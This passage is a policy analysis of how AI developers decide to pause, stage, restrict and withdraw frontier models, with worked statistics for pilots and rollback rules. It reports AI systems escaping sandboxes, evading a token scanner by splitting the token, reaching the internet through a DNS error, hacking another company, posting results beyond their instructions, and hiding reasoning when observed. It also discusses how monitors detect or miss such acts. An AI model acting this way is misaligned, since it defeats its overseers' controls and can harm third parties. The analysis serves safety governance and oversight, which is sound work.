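The calculation also shows that the most important unknown is how well the safeguards work. In the first two rows of the table, the expected cost of releasing with safeguards rises from 5 to 28.5 when their effectiveness falls from 100% to 50%. That increase of 23.5 units is about nine times the reduction in expected cost from a perfect test of the model's danger in the first row. A developer in this position should spend its next week attacking its own safeguards before refining its estimate of what the model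 can do.

Developers do know how much computing power some safeguards need. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, requires 20% extra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is slightly too high because adding 20% to every task would take up a sixth of the new total. eWeek also reported that OpenAI halts a process that triggers a monitoring alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule makes sense even without a probability estimate, since halting a process by mistake does little harm compared with letting a model break into another company.

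Expected-cost reasoning is least useful for the most extreme harms. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 million units and safeguards count as a loss of 5, the safeguards are justified at any probability of catastrophe above 0.0005%. No existing evaluation could show that a model's risk is that low. If the safeguards were imperfect, the calculation would also favour cancelling almost every model. A developer therefore needs a limit on acceptable risk that it can defend on other grounds, such as the one the EU Code of Practice requires.

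A developer could also choose figures to justify a decision it has already made, so it should set both the figures and its rule for combining results before the results arrive. Karnofsky's advice about safety frameworks applies here. He says companies should adopt rough practices early and keep revising them, and critics should look at how often companies revise them and whether they settle the questions they left open. A published estimate that the harm is 100 and the cost 5 would be easy to challenge, which is an advantage over an unexplained judgement that the risk is acceptable.

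### The delays of August and November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the second half of 2026. Many of these delays were to training or internal use, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

OpenAI's delay began on 7 August, when it paused Astra work that fell short of its new security rules. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It gave no date for restarting the large run. According to eWeek, the company was using the time to strengthen its safeguards and prepare a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It does not seem to have published the new framework by then,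 so publication was evidently not a condition for restarting.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

The company's chief executive announced its next delays on 30 November, in an essay on slowing the development of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a hold on releases and a separate delay to training, but some press reports merged the two. Johnson wrote that the delay to the model's release gave researchers six more weeks. The headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions only a release. But the essay's passage on training, as reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares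 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, applies the six weeks to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model develops its basic abilities. The passage on releases, which Johnson quotes, gives no length for the hold.

| | Hold on releases | Delay to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General release of new frontier models | The start of pretraining for the next model |
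| Stated reason | Misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models need | More time to protect the weights and improve alignment |
| Length | Open-ended | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Condition for ending | Better classifiers | Satisfactory progress on safety and security by January |

The hold on releases resembles the second row of the earlier table, in which safeguards exist but don't work well enough. The developer already knows that the model is capable and would learn little from another capability test, so it waits for better protection instead. The delay to pretraining was meant partly to prevent theft of the weights, which the company could not reverse. It could not have followed from a test of the new model, which did not exist yet, and Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it either.

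UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the pause to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. It was also training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Smaller research projects continued and would recover part, but not most, of the lost time.

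It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and they would be about half of a three-month lead. Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic was joining major share indexes at the end of the same day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock.

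Tech Trenches makes the stronger criticism that outsiders cannot check the delay. They never saw the original date in November, they will not see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic decides whether its own progress is satisfactory. A reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of training and was busy with the next stage, as it would have been anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a false claim. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, is better evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month there, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore accepted that Anthropic had delayed something.

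Anthropic could answer most of this criticism with little effort. METR already has staff inside the company who could confirm the planned and actual start dates. Anthropic could also publish the score that its classifiers must reach on a fixed set of attacks before it lifts the hold on releases. Without such a target, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifiers improved enough or the company lowered its standard.

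### The argument from competition

Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Safety frameworks contain a narrower version of this argument based on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what other companies' models already pose. A developer that looks only at marginal risk can justify weaker safeguards when a competitor has already released a dangerous model.

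In the first example, releasing the model without safeguards had an expected harm of 47 units. Suppose a competitor now offers an equally dangerous model without safeguards, and 90% of the harm would happen anyway because attackers would use that one. The first developer's release then adds only 4.7 units of expected harm, so safeguards that cost 5 units are no longer worth having, even though the model is as dangerous as before. But they would still be worth having if the share were below about 89%, and nobody can measure that precisely what attackers would have done with a different model.

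OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The company must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge publicly that it is making the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

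Under a separate passage in the framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This passage does not require a public announcement. Competition could therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI never formally used its clause on adjusting safeguards.

Anthropic puts its commitments about competitors in an appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, the company stopped promising to pause if it lacks a significant lead. The Next Web says the new policy commits Anthropic only to matching its competitors' safety efforts, whereas the 2023 policy ruled out training a model without adequate protections. This is somewhat too harsh, since Anthropic has also promised to keep its ASL-3 protections. Under its procedure for marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve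 any case that relies heavily on other companies' risks.

The best argument for such clauses is that a developer that withholds a model on its own may lose business without making anyone safer. Its customers can move to a less careful competitor, which gains revenue and influence, and attackers can use the competitor's model if it is just as useful to them. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with invented numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the most careful company moves fast, but a 60% chance when any other company does, then the most careful company lowers the chance by 20 percentage points by stopping alone.

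Amodei adds that a leading company can improve how other companies behave. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and writes that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that racing for the lead makes others race too, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. That weakens the case for protecting a lead at the expense of safety, because a company could give up part of its lead and keep much of its influence.

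The case against competitor clauses is that developers can each follow one sensibly and still all end up matching the least careful among them, which leaves everyone worse off. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, safeguards cost each of them 5 units, and attackers can do the full 47 units of expected harm if even one model lacks safeguards. If all five add safeguards, the total loss is 25 units. If one does not, the other four can each correctly reason that their own safeguards no longer prevent any harm, and drop them. The total loss is then 47 units.

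OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company can stay slightly more protective than a competitor while the standards of both fall. Developers also have a motive to underrate their competitors' safeguards, which they usually cannot inspect. The 80% and 60% in the argument for going ahead come from the company that wants to go ahead, and its competitors could produce the same figures in their own favor.

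On balance, a competitor clause is defensible only if it is hard to use. OpenAI's clause has the better conditions on proof and publicity, while Anthropic's policy requires approval by people outside management and sets a minimum level of protection that does not depend on competitors. A clause with all of these conditions would still let a developer respond to a reckless competitor, but would make it easier to spot a developer using competition as an excuse.

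A law requiring safeguards from every developer could remove much of the need for such clauses, because none could gain by leaving them out. Amodei supports a law that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. A delay of several months could use up most of that lead, though a six-week delay would use up only part of it.

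## Releasing in stages or to a limited group

A developer that doubts whether a model is safe can still release it in stages or to a limited group. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, with a review before each step. A limited release comes with no promise to widen access later. In 2019, OpenAI declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year (Mint, 2026).

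### Reducing harm and gathering evidence

A limited release can reduce harm while the model's safety is in doubt, because fewer people can misuse the model and its mistakes can damage fewer systems. It can also give the developer evidence that laboratory tests could not, because real users bring tasks, software and permissions that evaluators did not anticipate. Ordinary work also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, though it may still detect monitoring. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes monitoring after release and experience with other models already in use among the sources for the company's risk assessments.

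A limited release that reduces harm may produce little evidence about the model's safety. Suppose a developer gives a model to 50 trusted companies, which refuse to share their logs because their code is confidential. Few people can do harm with the model, but after three months the developer will know little more than it did at the start. If it instead gave the model to a random 1% of the public and recorded every session, it would learn a great deal, but a determined attacker could get access by opening enough accounts.

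| Design | Effect on harm during the stage | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users, no logs | Large reduction | Only what users choose to report |
| Vetted users, full logs | Large reduction | Accidents among people like them |
| Random 1% of the public, full logs | About 99% fewer accidents, but weak protection against determined attackers | Accidents and attempts at misuse |
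| Everyone, with dangerous functions off | Less misuse, but no fewer accidents in ordinary work | Accidents in ordinary work, and what people ask the blocked functions to do |

### How large a pilot has to be

Suppose that a model takes a serious unauthorised action, such as breaking into a system that nobody asked it to touch, once in every 100,000 sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance that a pilot of *n* sessions will show at least one such action is:

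1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

If a model takes a serious unauthorised action in one of every 100,000 sessions, a pilot of 20,000 sessions has an 18% chance of including at least one, so the developer would probably see nothing wrong. For a 95% chance, the pilot would need about 300,000 sessions. (This rearranges the 3/*n* rule to *n* ≈ 3/*p*, where *p* is the rate per session.) If the released product handled ten million sessions a day, the same model would take about 100 serious unauthorised actions every day.

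| Sessions in the pilot | Chance of seeing at least one incident | Average number of incidents | Daily incidents at full scale that a clean pilot could not exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18% | 0.2 | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 30 |

For a pilot with no incidents, the last column multiplies the highest incident rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, by the full product's ten million daily sessions. To exclude more than one incident a day, the developer would need 30 million sessions without an incident, or three days of the full product's traffic. No ordinary pilot is that large, so the developer should monitor the first days of a general release as closely as it monitored the pilot.

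The table also shows how gathering evidence can conflict with reducing harm. A pilot with a 95% chance of revealing the problem will cause three incidents on average. That may be acceptable if the incidents are unwanted purchases or deleted files, but not if one incident could help someone start a pandemic. A developer has to rely on laboratory tests and safeguards for dangers of that kind.

Real pilots also tend to be less informative than the formula suggests. If monitoring detects only half of the incidents, the developer needs 600,000 sessions instead of 300,000. Sessions on the same company's code are also not independent, and even thousands of them may never include the situation that causes the failure.

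### Setting the terms of a stage

For each stage, the developer has to decide who gets access, which functions to enable, what to record, how long the stage lasts, and what result is required to move to the next one.

If a limited release is meant to provide evidence about accidents, its users should resemble the model's eventual users. Security professionals may check the model's work more carefully than beginners would, and so have fewer accidents. Similarly, a developer learns little about how a function behaves in use while it is switched off. Switching functions on one at a time also makes it easier to tell which one caused a new problem.

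Logs need to cover whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them only when the program ran. Each step could pass a monitor that checked actions one by one.

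A stage should last until users have run a set number of sessions, since a calendar date doesn't guarantee any particular amount of evidence. If 2,000 users each run five sessions a day, the pilot will reach 300,000 sessions in 30 days. The sessions also have to be long enough for problems to appear. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A pilot that limited sessions to 30 minutes could not have revealed that behaviour.

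Before widening access, a developer might require 300,000 sessions without a serious incident. A model that averages one serious incident per 100,000 sessions would have a 5% chance of passing, but a model with a tenth of that rate would still have a 26% chance of failing. If the developer changes the model in response to an incident, it should restart the count, because the earlier sessions were with a different version.

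### Why vetted users reveal little about misuse

Accidents can happen with any user, but misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, and vetting is meant to keep such people out. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 members of the public would try to commit a serious crime with the model, compared with 1 in a million vetted users. A pilot with 5,000 members of the public would then have a 39% chance of including at least one such person, while a pilot with 5,000 vetted users would have a 0.5% chance.

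The vetted pilot would therefore show no serious misuse at least 99.5% of the time even if the safeguards were worthless, and all of the time if they were perfect. A clean record is almost equally likely either way, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguards work.

A developer can learn about misuse during a pilot by paying specialists to attack the product in the form it intends to release. It can also offer the model to the public with the most dangerous functions turned off and study the requests it blocks. Blocked requests show what people attempt but not how far they would have got, and skilled attackers may not reveal their methods while the most useful functions are unavailable.

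### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, worked with Anthropic directly in Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities reached the public. Anthropic gave no date for a general release.

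The main reason was the risk of misuse. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that 99% of the flaws it had found remained unpatched. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic found it and several others in 1,000 runs that cost only $20,000 in computing.

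Understanding AI adds that users might trigger the model's hacking abilities by accident, especially in coding tools that work directly on their own computers. Anthropic had already seen something similar in a test. Researchers asked an early version to escape its sandbox and contact a colleague, Sam Bowman. It escaped and emailed him, but it also published details of its method on public websites without being asked.

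The scheme made good sense as protection against misuse because it kept the model from most attackers and reduced the harm that a later release could do. Attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has repaired. In the earlier expected-cost example, repairs that halved the damage would raise the break-even probability for adding safeguards from 5% to 10%. Such a stage could reasonably end once software makers have repaired a chosen share of the serious flaws and users have installed the repairs.

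The scheme was less suited to finding out how the model would behave with the public, because its users were organisations with experienced security staff who could recognise when the model was going too far. It also could not show how well Anthropic's safeguards would resist attack, because it admitted so few potential attackers.

Wider releases followed in June. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". About half of that delay came before the April announcement. For the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on extra protections in the general-use version.

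Anthropic also stood to gain from Project Glasswing. According to Mint, Anthropic would pay the first $100 million of the participants' costs, but eventually charge them five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. It also benefited from the impression that its model was far ahead of the competition. The danger could still be real, and Mint took the participation of Google, a direct competitor, as a sign that the threat was credible.

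### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted access to certain functions rather than to the whole model. Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, so at first the company let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work and gave everyone else a version with stronger refusals and a monitor for unauthorised actions.

This arrangement lets most people use the model for ordinary work while making it harder for attackers to use its most dangerous skills. But refusing requests for hacking help does not prevent an unauthorised attack by the model itself, which may begin with an innocent request. General users depended on the model's training and the monitor for protection against such attacks.

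There was considerable doubt about Astra's behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) criticises OpenAI for releasing the model even though its testers had been unable to judge its safety. That fairly describes Apollo Research's position after three days of testing, but not that of every outside evaluator, since some reported definite findings. 80,000 Hours also notes that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, which could make logs from real use less informative too.

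The most worrying later result, the UK AI Security Institute's finding about unrequested supply-chain attacks, came from a simulation. The small group of testers might have seen the same behaviour, but only if they gave Astra long tasks with enough freedom to leave the assigned target. A better scheme would have set a separate condition for each doubt. OpenAI could have limited advanced cyber functions until its safeguards withstood determined attackers, and limited long unsupervised tasks until evaluators had enough evidence that the model stayed within its scope.

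### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a process with three stages: research, internal use by employees and external use by the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, its combined protections must pass a safety review of whether they are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. It trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates their work on virtual machines, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in the internal stage, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure. Containment then protects less, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, controls built into the system and live monitoring.

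Earlier in the year, OpenAI had given employees limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI, the model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, it was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but the competition's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model got round the sandbox and posted there. Earlier models had run into the same barrier and stopped.

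OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests. Improvements on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as tasks went on.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it.
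- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. Calling this "low-severity" seems too lenient, since the model did little harm only because the command failed. A developer should grade such incidents by the harm the action could have caused as well as the harm it did cause.

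After the replay, OpenAI restored limited access. It reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how many sessions there were. If there were 20,000, seeing no serious circumvention would still be consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 6,700 sessions.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the company for pausing and for publishing the details, but objects that better monitoring leaves the underlying fault in place if the model still wants to get round restrictions to finish its task. The objection is strongest for the step from internal to external use. Employees can report odd behaviour to the people who built the model, while many members of the public will not recognise it.

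### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a restriction on its internal use of new models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* reports that security and alignment work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use.

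A delay is meant to limit how fast AI systems can help build their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei as saying that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, it can use the newest model for capability research on 76 days, or 84% of the time. A 60-day wait would leave only 30 days. If AI help shortened the interval between models to 28 days, the 14-day wait would take up half of it. The 14-day wait therefore has little effect at first and more as development accelerates, although the company can keep using older models for research throughout.

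Staff can also use the two-week wait to test the model before it works on its successor. That is much longer than the three days Apollo had with Astra. But the restriction ends on a fixed date regardless of the test results, so a bad result would lengthen the wait only if Anthropic chose to do so or if another rule required it.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. Safety work can be hard to distinguish from other work. OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions for longer and presented this as an alignment improvement, but it also makes the model better at long tasks. METR's employees inside Anthropic could check whether the company observes the wait, if their access covers records of which models its researchers use and for what.

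### Where restricted access falls short

Keeping a model inside the company avoids the harm that a faulty public chatbot may do to many users, but other dangers remain. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, describes loss of control as one of two main threats. A faulty internal model could alter the code, tests or monitors that the company relies on to detect the fault.

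Serious risks can arise at the research stage, so a review held only before public release comes too late to address them. On 20 September, a model in training used an error in OpenAI's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company had no plans to release it.

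Releasing a model's weights openly rules out most staging. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw the copies, record how people use them or keep a function switched off. The developer can still run pilots on its own servers first, but those test the model with safeguards that users can later remove. So before publishing the weights, it needs evidence of how the model behaves without those safeguards and with whatever further training an attacker could afford. Giving the weights to a limited group is also risky, because a single leak would make them public.

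Other companies' open models can also shorten the time that a limited release is useful. Mint predicts that competitors will eventually develop hacking abilities like those of Mythos, and describes open-source developers, particularly in China, as less focused on safety. Giving defenders early access helps only if they fix their systems before attackers get a comparable model from someone else.

Commercial pressure tempts developers to move to the next stage on schedule, regardless of the evidence. 80,000 Hours notes that every week of delay gives competitors a chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has acknowledged that its pause in September hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company wants common standards so that careful developers are not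 at a disadvantage.

Suppose a developer plans a four-week pilot and expects 10,000 sessions a day, or 280,000 in total. If users run only 2,000 a day, it will have 56,000 sessions by the end, and its chance of having seen a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will be 43% instead of 94%. By then it may have promised the model to customers and told investors when to expect revenue. Opening the next stage on schedule would keep those promises, but the developer would not have the evidence the pilot was supposed to provide.

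Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described a better approach in August. She said staff could not continue work on the affected training runs until the runs met new requirements for stronger safeguards, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The equivalent for a pilot would be to announce in advance the required number of sessions and the acceptable result, and to give customers no date until the model has met both.

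## Conditions set in advance for withdrawing a model

A developer that has decided which results a model needs before a wider release should also decide which results would lead it to narrow access again. A rollback condition is an observation, chosen before release, that requires the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers need these conditions even after a careful pilot, because some failures are too rare to show up until millions of people use the product.

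### Why the developer should choose them before release

Before release, the developer can calmly discuss what would justify withdrawing the model, because nobody depends on it yet. After release, the model brings in revenue, customers have built products on it, and the executives who approved it would have to admit a mistake to withdraw it. The evidence is also likely to be ambiguous by then, perhaps a few incidents with several possible explanations, so it is easy to justify waiting.

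Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows some of the pressure a company can face when it restricts a model. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with hidden limits on some of its capabilities. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it backed down a day after the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The complaint was fair because the limits were hidden, but users would probably also protest against a restriction that was announced.

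Competitors add to the pressure to keep a model available. Anthropic had planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage, because it was short of computing capacity. In July it instead made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. Although this case was about pricing, subscribers would also question what they were paying for if a company withdrew its best model for safety reasons.

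The main argument against fixing conditions in advance is that nobody can foresee every failure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it had to withdraw its GPT-4o update, and a list of conditions written that spring would probably have left sycophancy out. A developer can address this by treating the conditions as a minimum, so that it must withdraw the model when one is met but can also do so when something else goes wrong. If it wants to loosen a condition after release, it should publish the change and get approval from someone who is not responsible for the model's revenue.

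### The parts of a usable condition

A developer might promise to "take appropriate action if we observe significant misuse or unexpected behaviour". If its model then deletes files belonging to four users in one day, one manager could call this significant and another could call it normal for a new product, because the promise allows both readings. A usable condition is specific enough to settle such questions in advance. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a coding agent.

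| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Unexpected behaviour | Serious unauthorised actions that a monitor flags and a reviewer confirms |
| Level | Significant | Four or more per 10,000 sessions |
| Period | Not stated | Any one day |
| Who must act | The company | The safety manager on duty, who needs nobody's approval |
| How fast | Promptly | Within an hour of the fourth confirmation |
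| What the developer switches off | Whatever is appropriate | Long unsupervised tasks at first, and the whole model if the cause is still unknown after 48 hours |
| What it must show before return | Not stated | The cause, a repair, and 6,000 sessions in a limited release without a serious incident |

By the 3/*n* rule, 6,000 sessions without an incident are enough to exclude an unacceptable rate of five per 10,000.

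The threshold for withdrawing a model has to be a rate of incidents per session. A threshold of four or more incidents a day would suit a product with 10,000 daily sessions, but if usage grew to 40,000, a model with the tolerable rate of one incident per 10,000 sessions would reach it on 57% of days. The developer also has to know how many incidents its monitor misses, because only detected incidents count toward the threshold.

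### Choosing the level

The same coding agent can show where the figure of four comes from. It handles 10,000 sessions a day, and the developer can tolerate an average of one incident a day but not five. If incidents are independent and the average is *λ* per day, the chance of exactly *k* in one day follows the Poisson distribution:

*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

The chance of four or more is 1 minus the chances of zero, one, two and three. At the unacceptable rate, this is:

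1 − *e*^(−5) × (1 + 5 + 12.5 + 20.83) ≈ 73.5%

At the tolerable rate, it is:

1 − *e*^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.17) ≈ 1.9%

So a rule of acting at four or more catches the bad rate on about three days in four, and if the problem continues, the chance of missing it for three days in a row is below 2%. A false alarm on 1.9% of days also sounds low. But the developer applies the rule every day, and over 30 days the chance of at least one false alarm is:

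1 − 0.981^30 ≈ 44%

A developer that withdrew a harmless model almost every other month would soon stop following its own rule. Raising the threshold to six reduces the monthly chance of a false alarm to about 2%, but the rule then detects the bad rate on only 38% of days.

Poor monitoring has much the same effect as setting the level too high. If the monitor detects half of all incidents, a model that averages five a day will appear to average 2.5, and the four-incident rule will trigger on only 24% of days.

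### Using the evidence of several days

The daily rule wastes information because it counts each day's incidents separately. Suppose the developer raises the alarm level to five incidents a day to avoid false alarms, and the model then has four on Monday and four on Tuesday. Neither day sets off the alarm, even though at the tolerable rate, two consecutive days with four or more incidents each would happen only about once in 2,800 pairs of days.

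A sequential test adds up the evidence as it arrives. A day with *x* incidents is more likely at the bad rate than at the tolerable one by a factor of:

5^*x* × *e*^(−4)

This factor is above 1 when *x* is more than 4 / ln 5, or about 2.5, so a day with three or more incidents is evidence of the bad rate and a day with two or fewer is evidence against it. The developer can keep a running score by adding each day's number of incidents, subtracting 2.5, and resetting the score to zero if it is negative. The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches 3. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test.

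In the example, the score is 1.5 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, which sets off the alarm. If there had been only one incident on Tuesday, the score would have returned to zero. The reset matters because a model can get worse after release, for instance when attackers discover a new jailbreak. Without the reset, 30 days with one incident each would lower the score to −45. A model that then began to cause five incidents a day would take more than 19 days to set off the alarm.

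The developer can calculate the chance of a false alarm over the whole month for any alarm level, and choose a level that keeps this chance acceptable. The table compares four rules, assuming the running score starts at zero when the problem begins.

| Rule | False alarm within 30 days | Catches the bad rate within 1 day | Within 2 days | Within 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more in a day | 44% | 73.5% | 93% | 98% |
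| 5 or more in a day | 10% | 56% | 81% | 91% |
| 6 or more in a day | 2% | 38% | 62% | 77% |
| Running score of 3 | 4% | 38% | 79% | 92% |

By the third day, the running score has detected the bad rate about as often as the five-incident rule, with less than half the false alarms. On average, it takes about half a day longer than the four-incident rule to raise an alarm. About three more incidents happen in that time, but the monthly false alarm rate is 4% instead of 44%. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the incidents are deleted files. If a single incident could kill people, the developer should not wait for repeated incidents before acting.

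Real incidents also come in clusters. One faulty software update at a large customer can cause five incidents in an afternoon, so both kinds of rule would give more false alarms than the table shows. The developer could count affected customers instead of incidents, or count incidents with the same cause as one.

### Answering a first alarm with a partial restriction

A false alarm does less damage if the first response is small. Suppose the developer believes there is a 1% chance that its model has reached the bad rate. A day with four or more incidents is about 39 times as likely at the bad rate (73.5% compared with 1.9%), which raises that chance to 28%, so the model is still more likely to be fine than not. A second such day would raise that chance to 94%, if nothing had changed in between.

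At 28%, it is hard to justify either switching off the whole product or doing nothing if the harms are moderate. The developer can turn off the function that caused the incidents, or make the model ask for permission before it acts outside the user's project. The developer can then read the records of the four incidents, and may learn more from them than from another day's count. Unrelated accidents would suggest bad luck, while four attempts to get round the same permission check would suggest a fault that will recur.

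A restriction also lowers the count, so a low count afterwards does not show that the model was safe before the restriction. Developers can also end up using partial restrictions to avoid ever withdrawing a model, so the hypothetical condition has a 48-hour limit.

A developer can partially restrict access to a model only if it has already built the means to enforce the restriction. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone.

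### OpenAI's rules for stopping research work

OpenAI has published parts of such a condition for its research work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule OpenAI announced in August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators look at what the model did, any reasoning it left and the whole sequence of events, and search for signs such as data theft or efforts to get round safeguards. OpenAI wants the alert to go out no more than 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to determine whether it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

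Besides reinforcement learning, the rule covers evaluations that involve tools, and from 7 August OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's work with tools.

The best feature of this rule is that staff stop a run if they cannot prove that nothing is wrong. Its weakest part is that it is unclear when the first 30 minutes begin. Constantin counts them from the suspicious activity itself, while Help Net Security counts them from when a concern surfaces, which could be much later if the classifiers are slow to react.

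A response within an hour would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying that incident.

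On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through the DNS error described earlier. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone was reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and OpenAI admitted that this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the August rule applied to this alert, the stop was about two hours late. The people on duty apparently took the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that no stop was necessary.

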